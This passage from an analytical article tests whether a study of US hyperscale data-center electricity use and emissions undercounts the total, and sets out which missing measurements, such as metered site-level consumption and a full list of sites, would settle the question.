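Emily Atkin, who writes the climate newsletter HEATED, calls the result "a massive, massive undercount" and blames Congress and state governments for letting technology companies disclose so little. Her main evidence is the 272 possible sites the team left out.

In the June preprint, Guidi and colleagues decline to call their total a lower bound, because the assumed load could be too high. As an estimate for all US hyperscale sites, the total is an undercount only if the missing sites outweigh any such error:

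actual total / estimated total = (actual u / 0.58) × (1 + M)

M is the capacity of the missing sites as a fraction of the 16,080 MW in the study, assuming the missing sites run at the same load as those in the study. The study undercounts if the result is above 1.

| Missing capacity | Example | Study undercounts if u is above |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 sites of average size | 0.53 |
| 25% | 101 sites of average size | 0.46 |
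| 34% | All 272 records, at half the average size | 0.43 |
| 67% | All 272 records, at average size | 0.35 |

At the bottom of the team's load range (u = 0.48), the study would be an undercount if it missed about 84 or more sites of average size. That is fewer than a third of the 272 records, so Atkin is probably right that the study undercounts. The team is also right not to say so with certainty, because with 40 missing sites at the same load, the estimate would be about 10% too high.

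The word "massive" is harder to defend. The team's figure of 120 TWh for all US hyperscale sites is 46% above 82 TWh, and emissions at that load would be about 38 Mt. But Atkin starts from 31 Mt, which already assumes the highest load, and emissions at 120 TWh would be only 22% above that. Under the broadest definition, which adds every wholesale data center in Muller's breakdown, the total would be about twice the central estimate.

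Atkin's explanation for the missing sites is partly right. Technology companies may be to blame for missing capacity figures, but not for outdated maps or badly placed addresses. A public register with addresses and capacities would have fixed both problems. The team also would not have needed a data use agreement that protects Baxtel's product as well as the operators.

### What each missing measurement would settle

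The CO2 figures below use the published study's average of 314 g/kWh where the measurement changes the amount of electricity.

| Missing measurement | What it would settle | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly metered electricity by site | How hard the 403 sites run, and whether Baxtel's capacities include cooling | 68 to 106 TWh, or 21 to 33 Mt |
| Full list of sites | How much hyperscale electricity the study leaves out | Up to about 55 TWh and 17 Mt more |
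| On-site generation | Which sites burn their own gas | Small in the study period, about 5.8 Mt a year by August 2026 |
| Hourly load | Which hours' power mix each site uses | Perhaps one point of fossil share, or 0.3 Mt |

Yearly meter readings are the top priority because they would replace the calculation for the 403 sites. De Vries-Gao's objection that nobody can validate the total would no longer apply. A researcher wouldn't need readings from all 403 sites. If sites typically differ from the average load by 0.20, a random sample of 100 would leave a typical error of 0.20 / √100, or 0.02, in u. That error equals about 2.8 TWh, compared with the 31 TWh between the study's lowest and highest scenarios.

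EIA could provide this check without publishing data on individual buildings. With Baxtel's permission, the team could give its list of sites to EIA. EIA could then match the sites to their survey responses and release only their combined capacity and electricity use. The result would cover 2026 or later, but the measured u would still be much better evidence than the team has now.

A full list of hyperscale sites could change the national total more than the meter readings would, but it wouldn't make the estimate for the 403 sites already in the study more accurate. The list would need opening dates and a consistent rule for counting campuses, so that researchers don't count a building twice or assign a full year's consumption to a site that opened in March.

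Records of on-site generation would matter mainly for a repeat of the study. They would need to include the fuel, the electricity produced and the type of generator.

Hourly readings would change the annual total least, but they are needed to test a company's claim that it uses clean power around the clock. They are also the most commercially sensitive of the four. UK Power Networks compromises by publishing half-hourly readings without the sites' names. An American version that also gave each site's grid region and size class would let researchers measure load patterns. In regions with only two or three large data centers, however, removing the names would do little to hide which site is which.
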